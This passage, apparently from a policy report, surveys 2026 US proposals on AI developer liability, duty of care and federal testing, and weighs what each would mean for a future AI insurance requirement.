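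Weil also helped to write liability bills in New York and Rhode Island. The host of The Cognitive Revolution says they apply when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it. The developer is then strictly liable if neither the user nor any intermediary company intended the act or could reasonably have expected it. This would fill a gap in negligence law and give insurers a liability to price, but it would not require anyone to buy insurance.

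The Trump administration has turned to liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better, Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and that courts have not settled how developers and users should share the blame.

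In Congress, most of the autumn's proposals dealt with liability or testing:

- Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under both civil and criminal law (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
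- Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
- Senator Maria Cantwell published principles for regulating AI that include a federal role in testing, as described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

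An earlier Senate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would also create a duty of care. It would override some state AI rules but let states give people more protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Anthropic gave lawmakers its own draft safety and security bill in October (Ghaffary, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026).

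Trahan's proposal would probably do the most for a future insurance requirement, because it concerns the strangers whom insolvency-triggered cover is meant to protect. The Hawley–Murphy bill would help with civil claims but not with criminal fines, which insurance generally cannot pay. The September draft's federal duty of care would give victims a clearer claim if they could sue under it, but if its override of state law extended to ordinary tort suits, insurers might owe less than they do now.

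Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. They are preparing bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Test results would help insurers set premiums, and clearer liability rules would establish which losses developers need to insure against. The schedule's preparatory year would fit well in those bills, since registering developers and testing their solvency would not require anyone to sell a policy yet.
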